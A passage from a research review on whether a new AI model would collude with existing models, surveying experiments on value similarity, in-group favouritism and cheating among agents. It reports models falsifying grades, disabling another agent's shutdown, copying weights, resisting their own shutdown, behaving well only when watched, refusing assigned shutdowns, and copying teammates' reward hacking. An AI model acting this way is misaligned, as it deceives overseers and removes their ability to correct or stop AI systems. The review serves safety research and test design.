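Such gaps are likely to be common because developers share post-training data and methods. Tice and colleagues used the Allen Institute's public collection of 2.15 million conversations, which takes its safety examples from three other public collections. They point out that these examples mostly concern misuse, such as toxic text and dangerous requests, and much less often deception or power-seeking by the model itself. Any developer that uses the collection gets the same strengths and omissions.

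Developers also share written ideals. Anthropic researchers popularised "helpful, honest and harmless" as a description of a good assistant in 2021, and developers elsewhere still use it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the intended character in much more detail, and Anthropic lets anyone reuse the document for any purpose without permission. A competitor could therefore train a model on it without sending Claude a request. A developer might also collect it from the web without intending to. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the document to write training data, so the same ideal can also reach other models through Claude's text.

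Similar training can turn a slight lean in the data into a strong one. In the survey experiments by Liu and colleagues, models sided with the majority view more often than their training examples did. If 70 per cent of the answers matched one group's opinion, for instance, the model typically sided with that group on more than 70 per cent of the questions it had learned about. This happened with base models from three developers, and the order of training methods affected the exaggeration more than the choice of base model did. Reasoning before answering removed most of the exaggeration, though the model still leaned the same way. Two developers whose examples slightly favoured keeping quiet about a teammate's mistakes could end up with models that strongly favoured it, even if they had pretrained those models separately.

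### How alike the models' values are

The largest claims of similarity come from surveys of models' values. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading models of 2025, five American and five Chinese, on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, power, benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). The models filled in a standard questionnaire and chose what to do in 3,000 dilemmas adapted from requests for advice on Reddit. Each dilemma had four options, each expressing a different value.

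The team gave each model a profile of ten scores and correlated the profiles. A correlation of 1 means that two profiles rise and fall together, 0 means that they are unrelated, and −1 means that one rises where the other falls. On the dilemmas, every pair of models had a correlation between 0.99 and 1.00. On the questionnaire, most pairs had correlations above 0.85, but Gemini's average correlation with the others was 0.70. Correlations between individual people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

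These figures may overstate how alike the models are. The profiles record how often a model chose each value overall, so two models could have the same profile and still answer many dilemmas differently. Each person also answered only about 107 dilemmas, compared with thousands for each model, and chance makes profiles based on fewer answers look less alike.

The average human profile also correlated with the models' profile, at 0.99 on the dilemmas and 0.91 on the questionnaire. Much of the agreement may simply reflect which advice is sensible. The match with humans also means that values shared among models need not be hostile to people. On the questionnaire, the models ranked self-direction, universalism and benevolence near the top and power near the bottom. If the six models acted on that ranking, they would be unlikely to join a group seeking advantage at people's expense.

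Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached a less reassuring conclusion in *Do LLMs Have Values?* after putting 150,000 questions to each of 106 models and comparing the answers with about 95,000 responses to the World Values Survey. The models clustered at what the team calls the idealised edge of human values, giving the kind of answers people are supposed to give. The team measured distance by both the difference between average answers and the difference in how much answers vary. The greatest distance between any two countries was 0.484, and most models were further than that from even the country closest to them. Of 21 representative models, 11 also varied less in their answers than the population of any country.

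The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Correlation compares only the pattern of values, whereas Zhang and colleagues' distance also reflects how strongly someone holds them. Models can therefore rank values much as people do and still express them more strongly and uniformly. Huang and colleagues likewise found that their models differed from people mainly in giving higher scores.

The models may also share priorities that many people would question. *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 5,728 real dilemmas from Reddit. All three tended to favour exploration and personal growth over benevolence and connection with others. This preference hardly suggests strong group loyalty, but a model that advises someone to leave home for a better job might still protect another model.

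### Whether preferences converge as models grow

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) made a broader claim, that capable models develop coherent preferences which become more alike across model families as the models grow. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, describe the method. Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, then estimated how much utility, or value, each model placed on each outcome. They allowed for inconsistent answers by giving each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ. The probability that a model chooses A over B is then

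P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

where Φ is the standard bell-curve function that turns a gap into a probability. Equal averages give 50 per cent, and a gap as large as the bottom term gives about 84 per cent. Larger models fitted this pattern better, and their estimated utilities resembled one another more closely.

If the claim holds, newer and larger models should have more in common with existing models than today's small models do. But similar preferences would not necessarily make them allies. Mazeika and colleagues reported that some models valued their own wellbeing above people's. If six models each put themselves first, their preferences are similar but their interests conflict, as with the self-regarding copies discussed earlier.

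Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, questioned whether the preferences are as orderly as the fitted utilities imply. They took 100 of the same outcomes and wrote three better and three worse versions of each. A model with coherent preferences should choose a better version of an outcome at least as often as a worse one. They tested this against 30 fixed alternatives and counted how often all seven versions, including the original, came out in order.

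| Model | Sequences in order without reasoning | Sequences in order with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4, the largest | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The largest model was less coherent than the middle one, with or without reasoning. The test is strict, because one slight dip spoils a whole sequence, but the result still weakens the case that size alone pushes models towards one settled set of values.

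### Why the surveys predict little about joining

A model's preferences also change with its task. Trhlik and colleagues asked five models to make more than 1.2 million choices, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models kept the broad order of their priorities, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. If a model with no context treats one life in one region as worth two in another, a typical change of context could raise that figure to about five.

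Choices about harm, self-preservation and fairness between groups were among the most sensitive to context. A model asked whether it would protect another AI may therefore say one thing and do another when working as an agent in a company's accounts department. The contexts also moved all five models' country preferences in the same direction. For example, all five became more favourable to poorer countries when writing a video script. Being in the same situation might therefore shift several models' behaviour together, even if their preferences initially differ.

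Stated preferences are also a poor guide to effort. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) measured which outcomes seven models preferred, then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund either an outcome the model ranked highly or one it ranked low. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect, whereas urging the models to try hard improved the work in 25 of them.

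This matters for v, the weight an entrant gives other models' gains. A model might consistently choose "another AI survives" over "a company saves money" in a survey and still do nothing to bring that about. Huang and colleagues found a similar gap. The values models professed on the questionnaire had a correlation of only 0.32 with those they chose in the dilemmas, and the correlation for people was only slightly higher, at 0.41.

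Zhou and Ackerman found that one kind of outcome did affect the work. When winning would fund something harmful, judges preferred the model's entry to one written with no cause attached only 40.5 per cent of the time. The models may share a dislike of harm that influences their conduct, which would make them less useful to a harmful bloc. But doing worse work without saying so is a form of concealment, and a model could do the same to people whose aims it disliked.

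### What differs by country and by developer

The surveys give little reason to divide models into Chinese and Western camps. Huang and colleagues found that the two groups made nearly identical choices. Zhang and colleagues sorted their human respondents into five types and matched each model to the nearest one. Two of the types are "Conventional Authority", which is high on power and low on excitement, and "Dynamic Challenger", which is high on excitement, power and self-direction. The distance scores below use a scale on which the human consensus scores 0.527.

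| Model | Developer's country | Distance score | Nearest human type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao 1.5 | China | 0.536 | Conventional Authority |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | US | 0.608 | Conventional Authority |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | US | 0.643 | Dynamic Challenger |
| DeepSeek Chat | China | 0.920 | Dynamic Challenger |
| GPT-4.1 | US | 1.027 | Dynamic Challenger |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | US | 1.505 | Conventional Authority |

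Two Claude models match different types, while Doubao and DeepSeek differ from each other more than Doubao differs from either Claude. The scores vary almost threefold, so the models cluster more loosely than the description of a single concentrated core suggests. Trhlik and colleagues also found that models' preferences between countries did not follow where the models were developed. On subjective questions such as which country has more interesting culture, models from France, China and the United States all leaned towards poorer countries.

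Chinese and Western models differ on politics. Chinese regulations require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". The effects of this requirement would hardly show in answers to questions about careers and friendships. But a model that avoids criticising a government could treat other AIs the same way as a model without that restriction.

Developers' written rules address relations with other AIs more directly. Claude's constitution tells Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight of AI, and generally to prioritise this over its other values. The wording covers AI in general, so helping another developer's model escape correction would break the rule. The constitution also explicitly tells Claude not to aid or collude with other AIs, including copies of itself, in unsafe behaviour.

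OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, relies more on who has authority. It ranks instructions by source, and text that reaches a model through a tool or a web page has no authority by default, so a request for help that an existing model sent this way would count as information, not an order. The Model Spec also forbids a model from pursuing its own survival or gathering resources as an end in itself, both of which are likely motives for joining a bloc.

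A commenter in a forum discussion of *Claude's new constitution* relayed an argument that OpenAI's approach is safer. A model trained to care about long-term goals might decide that it had to escape human control for the greater good, whereas a model that only follows instructions would have no such reason to escape. Models that shared the same ideals might also reach that conclusion together. Askell and colleagues anticipate this danger and ask Claude to respect oversight even when it is confident in its own ethical reasoning against doing so. The instruction-following model has a different weakness, because whoever controls its instructions could tell it to cooperate with the bloc. The commenter also expected both kinds of model to end up with long-term goals, though OpenAI's would get them through instructions.

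A new model that followed either set of rules would not join a bloc, but a ban on collusion alone does not make a model report the bloc.

The rules also have to affect behaviour in situations that the developer didn't train for. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) told Anthropic's researchers that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Seven months earlier, Kutasov and colleagues had described training that carried over well, so the successes seem to be exceptions that depend on the method. Two developers could therefore publish quite different rules and still have models that behave alike when another AI asks for help.

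### What a developer would have to change

Changing only the sixth model's name, country or random starting weights would do little to set it apart. The most promising changes are to the training text about AI and to the post-training examples that involve other models.

A developer could change the text without starting training again from scratch. Tice and colleagues obtained most of the benefit by adding documents about well-behaved AIs only in midtraining, the last tenth of their base model's training. Average performance on seven tests of ability fell by at most four percentage points. To discourage new models from joining a bloc, the documents should show AIs reporting other AIs, including models they have worked with for a long time. OpenAI's results suggest that much of the effect may fade unless the developer reinforces it in later training.

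The post-training examples about other models' misconduct should explain why reporting it is right. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on examples in which the assistant declined to misbehave reduced misconduct on three tests from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also set out the assistant's ethical reasoning, misconduct fell to about 3 per cent.

Models trained on a much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised users facing their own ethical dilemmas, did equally well on those tests and better on a broader audit. A developer could write similar conversations about a nurse whose colleague falsifies records, or an accountant whose firm hides a loss, and test whether the model applies the lesson to cases involving AIs. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* also reports that teaching models the content of their written rules before alignment training improves how they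 generalise.

The developer should also write its own criteria for the grader and check what they reward. If the criteria favour smooth teamwork, for example, they may penalise an agent that stops a project to report its partner. A grader using those criteria could undo the effect of changing the examples.

To test whether these changes made a substantive difference, the developer could train a second version of the model with the usual text, examples and grader. It could then give both versions cases that neither had seen, such as a model from another company asking for help hiding a failed safety test. If both versions report the request equally often, the changes have made little difference that matters here, even if the two answer a values questionnaire differently.

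## Testing whether models favour other models

To find out whether a new model would take an existing model's side, researchers have to give it a choice in which helping that model hurts a person, and see what it does. Comparing the two models' answers to a values survey isn't enough, because they could give the same answers and still act as rivals, or answer differently and still cover for each other.

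### What a good test needs

Suppose the sixth model checks invoices for a company and discovers that another AI agent has overcharged a customer and hidden the error. The company will withdraw the agent if the sixth model reports this. Otherwise, the agent stays in use and the customer loses the money.

Keeping quiet should also cost the sixth model something, such as points on its own task. By raising that cost until the model stops helping, researchers can estimate v, the weight it gives other models' gains. They can also change one feature of the scenario at a time:

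| What the researchers change | What a difference in the reporting rate would suggest |
|---|---|
| The agent's family name, with the same model behind it | The tested model responds to the label |
| The model behind the agent, with the same name | It responds to how the agent writes or behaves |
| Whether the agent has a family name at all | It needs a label to tell kin from strangers |
| A human clerk in place of the agent | It favours AIs over people, or people over AIs |
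| Whether the agent will learn who reported it | It hopes for a favour or fears retaliation |
| How much the customer loses | It weighs the person's interests against the agent's |

Most published experiments have only some of these features. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, explain that this limits the conclusions because the same generous act can come from different motives, which can lead to different behaviour later. A model may give up points for another because it values the other's success for its own sake, expects something in return, or believes that a similar model will use the points for goals they share. A model that values a copy's success for its own sake should keep helping when the copy's rewards conflict with its own, while a model that helps only because they share goals should stop.

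Perrault and Wilder recommend testing why a model favours another by changing something that should matter under only one explanation. If a model gives less once it knows the recipient will never hear of its choice, it was giving partly to get something in return. If it treats two recipients differently although both would be equally useful to it, it probably cares more about one of them. Equal treatment wouldn't show whether it cares about them, because it might care about both equally or about neither.

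Perrault and Wilder tried this approach in a simulated economy where each model pays 10 credits a round for its computing and shuts down permanently if its balance falls below zero. In one version, the tested model has 9 credits and another model has 20. The tested model chooses among pairs of assignments that pay each of them different amounts, and the other model is never told of the choice. They found that different models cooperated for substantively different reasons. They also warn that changing how a task is framed can dramatically change a model's behaviour, so a result from one scenario may not hold in another.

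### Protecting another model from shutdown

Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested what models do when following their instructions would cause another AI's shutdown. They used three Chinese models (DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7) and five American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Flash). Each model worked at a fictional company, where it either graded another agent's work or managed a server that held that agent's weights. Nobody asked the models to prevent the shutdown, and they only had information about how well they had worked with the other agent.

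All eight models sometimes protected the other agent against their instructions. They gave it false grades, disabled its shutdown or moved its weights to another server. Some behaved properly only when they expected people to be watching. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reported some of the highest rates. In 99.7 per cent of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of an agent it had worked well with, and Gemini 3 Pro moved another agent's weights in up to 97 per cent.

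Claude Haiku 4.5 instead refused openly, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the other agent deserved an appeal. Open refusal still interferes with human control, but it is much less useful to a bloc than secretly falsifying a grade, because the people in charge know that the model has refused. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers warned that agents might become reluctant to recommend shutdowns or report system failures, which is what people would need an auditing model to do.

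Models protected other agents more often when they had good relations with them, but good relations were not necessary. An early version of the study covered seven of the models, and all seven also protected agents with which they had a hostile or unsuccessful history. A model that protects an agent it has reason to distrust might also protect an existing model it has never encountered.

Knowing of another agent also made some models more likely to resist their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown 31 per cent of the time when it knew of another agent, compared with 1 per cent when it did not. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that if it were shut down, the other agent would "lose its partner". Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, found larger increases in a separate experiment with four models. GPT-4o's rate of self-preservation rose from 1 to 43 per cent, and Gemini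 3 Flash's from 2 to 83 per cent. A developer that tests a new model only on its own could therefore see it accept shutdown and wrongly expect it to do the same among other models.

### Whether the result holds up

The scenarios were artificial. Each took place at an invented company, with a record of the two agents' relationship placed where the tested model would find it. Potter's team partly addressed this by running the weights scenario in two software frameworks that companies use to build agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still moved the weights frequently. The frameworks made the tools realistic, but the story was still invented.

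The instructions may also have been ambiguous. A model told to clear a server might regard moving valuable files elsewhere as ordinary caution. Wording strongly affects the results of experiments on models' own shutdown. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, in which resistance varied with how strongly and clearly the instructions told the model to allow shutdown. Google DeepMind found that scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts no longer stressed the importance of the model's goal. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language.

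*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, offers better evidence on this point. In it, another model classified Kimi K2.5's written reasoning. In 99 per cent of the cases where Kimi protected the other agent, it wrote that this conflicted with its instructions and gave a justification. If its written reasoning is a fair guide, misunderstanding explains little of Kimi's behaviour.

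The replication covered five of the original eight models. In most scenarios, these models again gave more protection to agents they had a better history with. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but Gemini 3 Flash's differed by more than 20. Potter's team reran Gemini 3 Flash in the original set-up and also got different figures, perhaps because Google had changed the service. The 99.7 per cent figure may therefore no longer describe that model, although the general tendency seems real.

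The replication also replaced the agent with a human employee who would be fired after a low grade. The four models tested did not differ significantly in their rates of misconduct when the person, rather than the AI, was under review. This result matters most for judging whether a new model would join a bloc, because it suggests that the models were reluctant to harm whoever was under review rather than loyal to AIs in particular. A model with that reluctance might also protect the customer whom the bloc was cheating.

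A model that is equally lenient toward AIs and people in separate trials might still favour one over the other when their interests conflict. Potter's team has begun to test such conflicts. In the original scenarios, people lost accurate grades and control over which AIs kept running, but no identifiable person was hurt. Models might protect an agent less often if doing so cost a customer money.

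A test for only one kind of misconduct can also miss the tendency. The replication followed the smaller Olmo 3 model through post-training. Between supervised fine-tuning and the finished model, the sum of its rates for the four kinds of misconduct fell only from 16.3 to 15.1 per cent. The rate of moving weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8 per cent, but the rate of behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7 to 5.0 per cent.

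### Generosity between models

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) studies how models treat each other in more ordinary work. It defines welfare regard as a disposition to consider, for another's sake, how one's actions might benefit or harm them. It measures only behaviour consistent with this disposition, since a model could share resources for other reasons.

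The team, based at Anthropic and its fellowship programme, tested Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in seven settings. Depending on the setting, the model supervised an agent that was receiving abusive comments, saw a peer struggling with a proof, monitored a hostile conversation, designed unpleasant experiments on other models, or controlled one of three kinds of resource that another agent needed. Claude showed apparent regard 38 per cent of the time, and the other four 27 to 32 per cent.

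In two of the resource settings, helping the other agent required a clear sacrifice. In one, the tested model had just enough computing capacity for its own six batches of software tests, and a quarter of that capacity would have cleared the other agent's entire backlog. In the other, it had a budget for six items, and giving up one would have covered all eight items on the other agent's list. The table shows how often each model gave when the recipient was the same model and when it was one of the other four.

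| Tested model | Gave capacity to the same model | Gave capacity to other models | Gave money to the same model | Gave money to other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75% | 26% | 45% | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 94% | 0% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 85% | 15% | 6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 50% | 98% | 0% | 24% |
| Kimi K3 | 100% | 98% | 8% | 3% |

GPT-5.5 almost always gave away computing capacity and almost never gave money, so a single value of v could not describe it. Claude clearly favoured its own model in both settings. Grok favoured other models over its own, but Grok recipients also asked for help less often than other recipients, which may explain part of the difference. Across all five models, neither setting showed a reliable preference for the same model.

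Across the study, Claude showed apparent regard for other Claude models 48 per cent of the time and for models from other families 36 per cent of the time. Gemini also treated its own family better, mainly when dealing with subordinates and peers, while Grok treated other Grok models worse. No model's rates for its own family and for other families differed by more than 13 points. A gap of that size is large enough to matter over thousands of decisions, but too small to predict how a model will act in any one of them.

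Generosity in the budget setting is also hard to convert into a value of v, because the result depends on the unit. If we count items, a model that gives up one so that another agent can have eight needs a v of at least one eighth. If we count money, it gives up an item worth $1,875 so that the other agent can buy goods worth $1,987, which needs a v of at least about 0.94. Both agents were also buying for the same department, and Claude sometimes justified its gift as best for the department. A model that cared only about its employer's interests could have made the same gift.

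The tested model's job description had a stronger effect than the recipient's identity. Claude almost always gave capacity when the researchers made it responsible for how all the agents shared it, but almost never did when it was responsible only for its own service. An auditing model told to keep a whole team of agents working could therefore be more lenient than the same model told to protect customers.

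When Claude designed experiments on other models, it also expressed more concern for larger ones, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between concern and number of weights. If this carries over to other situations, Claude would sympathize more with leading incumbents than with small models that do narrow jobs.

Cassel and colleagues did not establish that regard for other models leads to collusion, and the resource settings involved no obvious harm to a person. In the experiment-design setting, some models refused requests or gave their subjects a way to stop, but the team saw no covert sabotage. Only Kimi refused the two experiments the team considered most valuable for safety, about 1 per cent of the time. The paper also cites a study in which Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged research that threatened another model's ability to withdraw consent, after researchers had written the start of its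 response to express concerns about welfare.

### Whether kinship or the name does the work

Claude could be favouring its own family because it recognises how another Claude writes, or because it sees the recipient's name. Cassel and colleagues separated these explanations in the budget setting by giving some recipients a false name. Only the tested Claude saw the false name, so it could not affect the recipient's behaviour. The table shows how often Claude gave up an item.

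| Recipient's actual model | Named as Claude Opus 4.8 | Named as GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59% | 15% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 26% |

Overall, recipients named Claude received money in 55 per cent of sessions and those named GPT in 21 per cent. The actual model behind the name made almost no difference. Recipients that were really Claude received money 37 per cent of the time, and those that were really GPT 39 per cent. In this setting, Claude responded to the recipient's name and not to any similarity it could detect between the recipient and itself.

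A lineage record is therefore a poor guide to which models a new model will treat as family. Claude would not recognise a competitor's model under that model's own name, even if it had learned most of its skills from Claude, but could favour an unrelated model that called itself Claude. A model can also misidentify its own family. The Gemma student that learned from a Qwen model posing as GPT came to rank GPT first as its own identity. Researchers could test whether such a student also favours agents named GPT.

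Claude's explanations did not reliably reveal the bias. It usually said that giving money to an agent with Claude's name was the efficient choice, and that it refused agents with other names because it had to focus on its own task. Cassel and colleagues checked 510 transcripts in which the recipient was a Claude model. In about 10 per cent, Claude admitted that identity had influenced it, and in 71 per cent it did not mention identity. The team could read only summaries of Claude's reasoning, so the full reasoning may have mentioned identity more often. Comparing decisions under different names is still a better test than asking a model why it helped.

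### What family names do to a group

Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) found that names can also divide larger groups. Their paper, *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested groups of 9 to 25 agents in two cooperative games. The agents came from up to five open-weight model families. In one game, they had to elect a leader with at least three quarters of the votes. In the other, they had to agree on whom to remove until only a small group was left. All the agents won or lost together, so none gained by favouring its own family.

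The team compared true family names, shuffled names and no names. It grouped agents that agreed with one another into clusters and scored how closely these matched the families, from about 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). With nine agents divided equally among three families, the leader election scored 0.08 without names, 0.53 with true names and 0.35 with shuffled names. The removal game scored 0.04, 0.76 and 0.69 respectively. With shuffled names, the clusters followed the displayed names instead of the real families. Groups also divided when the labels were only colours.

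When agents could see each other's model family names, they needed 30 per cent more rounds on average to reach a decision than when the names were hidden, and their success rate fell from 96 to 81 per cent. A bloc of models from several developers might have the same trouble coordinating, although most groups that could see the names still succeeded. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding family names from agents that work together, which would help a bloc as much as a legitimate team.

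Family names also affect whom a model believes. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, asked 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer, after showing them seven participants who all gave the same wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3 per cent of the time when the participants had no group label, 16.4 per cent when they belonged to the model's own family, and 6.9 per cent when they belonged to another family.

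The drop for another family was statistically significant, but the rise for the model's own family was not. The rise became significant when the team left out one small model that conformed unusually often without labels. The models also followed AI participants more often (17.4 per cent) than human ones (11.8 per cent). That difference is a more direct sign of siding with AIs than generosity about computing capacity is, because the models gave more weight to an AI's error than to a person's.

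A correct answer from a member of the other group could make a model more likely to follow a wrong majority from its own group. In this situation, the model followed the majority 21.4 per cent of the time, averaged over groups defined by family names, AI and human labels, and arbitrary colours. If several models from the sixth model's family approved false accounts, a correct objection from one competitor might make the sixth model more likely to approve them too. Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of these effects, so they may be weaker in agents that reason at length.

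### Favouritism that models learn by watching

Agents can also learn from their group whom to favour. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, put agents into small societies, usually of eight, and split each society into two groups with meaningless names. For ten rounds, each agent divided points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Chen then measured how many more points out of ten each agent gave to its own group than to the other.

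Earlier studies let agents give points away without losing any themselves, and found strong favouritism based on a group's name alone. When Chen let the agents keep points, most of this favouritism disappeared, and the agents were influenced mainly by what they had seen in earlier rounds. The table shows some of the 18 models tested.

| Model | Effect of the name when giving is free | Effect of the name when giving has a cost | Extra effect of ten earlier rounds when giving has a cost |
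|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 7.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

This may also apply to the groups that split along family lines, since their members lost nothing by favouring their own. They might split less if they lost something by doing so. However, Claude Opus 4.8 still preferred its own name when that meant losing something, so a real family name may influence some models more than an arbitrary one.

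Chen wrote histories for the agents to find out how history produced the effect. When both groups had shared equally, favouritism fell almost to zero. When an agent's own group had favoured the other side, the agent did so too. All 15 OpenAI models showed this pattern, and the stronger ones also gave more to a generous outsider than to a stingy member of their own group. The agents were largely copying what they had seen. They treated strangers with the same group name the same way, so a newcomer could benefit from favouritism it hadn't earned.

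GPT-6 Astra and the two newer Claude models divided points almost equally after ordinary rounds. But Astra became strongly biased after a scripted history in which the groups had behaved very differently. A new model that looks impartial on release could therefore become biased after seeing a group of existing models favour one another. Testers should measure bias both before and after the model has seen such behaviour.

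Chen also tested recruitment by letting agents leave their group for a richer one. The agents did not leave unprompted, even when moving was free, but many of the weaker models moved after the richer group invited them. A test of whether the sixth model would join a bloc should therefore include a direct invitation, since seeing that the bloc is prosperous may not be enough to make it join.

The size of these effects depends on how the task is worded. For GPT-4.1 mini, rewriting the task in plain prose reduced the effect of the earlier rounds from 3.8 points to about zero. The effect stayed substantial in nine stronger models under all four wordings that Chen tried. A test of a new model should therefore include several wordings of the same choice.

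### Models that suspect a test

Models often recognise tests, which makes good behaviour in these experiments hard to interpret. In Potter and colleagues' scenarios, some models behaved properly only when they thought people were monitoring them. Similarly, a model that suspected it was being tested might report another agent's misconduct but conceal it in real work. The model could also behave worse in a test than in real work, if it treated the scenario as a story in which AIs are supposed to rescue each other.

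Cassel and colleagues found that models mentioned a possible test in fewer than 1 per cent of transcripts, but the researchers still expect test awareness to have influenced the results. Models can suspect a test without mentioning it. They also sometimes mistake real work for a test, so their behaviour under suspicion can be relevant to real use. Suspicion should affect two versions of a scenario about equally if they differ only in the other agent's name. Comparing them therefore gives a better estimate of favouritism between model families than of how often a model would misbehave in a real company.

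### Whom each kind of favour would recruit

General regard for AIs and favour for one's own family would have opposite effects on a bloc. In the first example of the joining condition, the new model joins if it values the other members' gains at more than one third of its own. A model that gives every other AI's gains a weight of 0.4 would join no matter which companies had made the five incumbents, and each new model with the same regard would enlarge the bloc.

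Suppose instead that the new model gives its own family a weight of 0.8 and every other AI 0.1, and that the five incumbents would share the benefits of its joining equally. If none of the incumbents belongs to its family, their average weight is 0.1 and the new model stays out. If one does, the average is 0.24, still too low. If two do, the average is 0.38 and the new model joins. A bloc of models from many developers would then struggle to recruit newcomers, while a bloc dominated by one developer could easily recruit that developer's next model.

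A preference for models from the same family could also break up an existing bloc. Existing models from five developers might each prefer to help their own successors, and split into rival blocs that compete for resources. Rivalry would give some of them a reason to report the others, though not a reason to care about people. It would also offer little protection if one company's models handled most tasks, because most of the bloc's likely members would then belong to the same family.

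The existing experiments do not support a single answer for all new models. Models protected other agents from shutdown regardless of family, but they protected human employees about as often. Claude favoured its own name, Grok favoured other models, and several of the newest models ignored arbitrary group names. For the sixth model, the most informative test would compare how often it reports the same misconduct by an agent with its own family's name, an agent with a competitor's name, an unnamed agent and a human clerk.

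A developer can reduce an auditing model's favouritism towards models from its own family by removing names from everything it reads, as long as the other agents cannot identify themselves in their messages. Removing names would not reduce favouritism towards AIs in general. If the auditor is lenient towards every AI agent but strict with the human clerk, its developer has to change the model's training or give the job to a different model.

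## What newcomers do when a group is already breaking the rules

A new model that doesn't favour other AIs could still join a bloc by copying what its members do. The closest experiments concern reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is checked. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on whether agents cheat like this after seeing a teammate do it. They used 20,111 agents running on six leading models, five from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Vaid preregistered the experiments, fixing the design and predictions before collecting results.

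Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and required them to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. Honest agents reported the fault or submitted correct code that failed, while cheating agents made the faulty test pass. In the team experiments, agents could usually open a shared record of their teammates' code, which showed whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected each entry.

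### How one cheat spreads

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments, cheated 7 per cent of the time when working alone. In teams, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those that had seen only honest work. This comparison may exaggerate the effect of seeing a cheat, because a problem that tempted one teammate probably tempted the others too. Vaid therefore also gave agents prepared records containing different numbers of accepted cheats. The table shows how often three of the models then cheated.

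| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 cases where it had a teammate's accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test.

Rejecting a cheat gave little protection. Most Luna agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected; a rejected entry still contains working code that passes the test. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves.

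Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on new work. When given a second problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of them cheated, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39 per cent, so most of the effect disappeared without the earlier conversation. The effect could last longer if the cheats entered a shared memory or a later model's training data, but Vaid leaves that question open.

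Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the round after it first cheated to 30 per cent three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the rest 2 per cent. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

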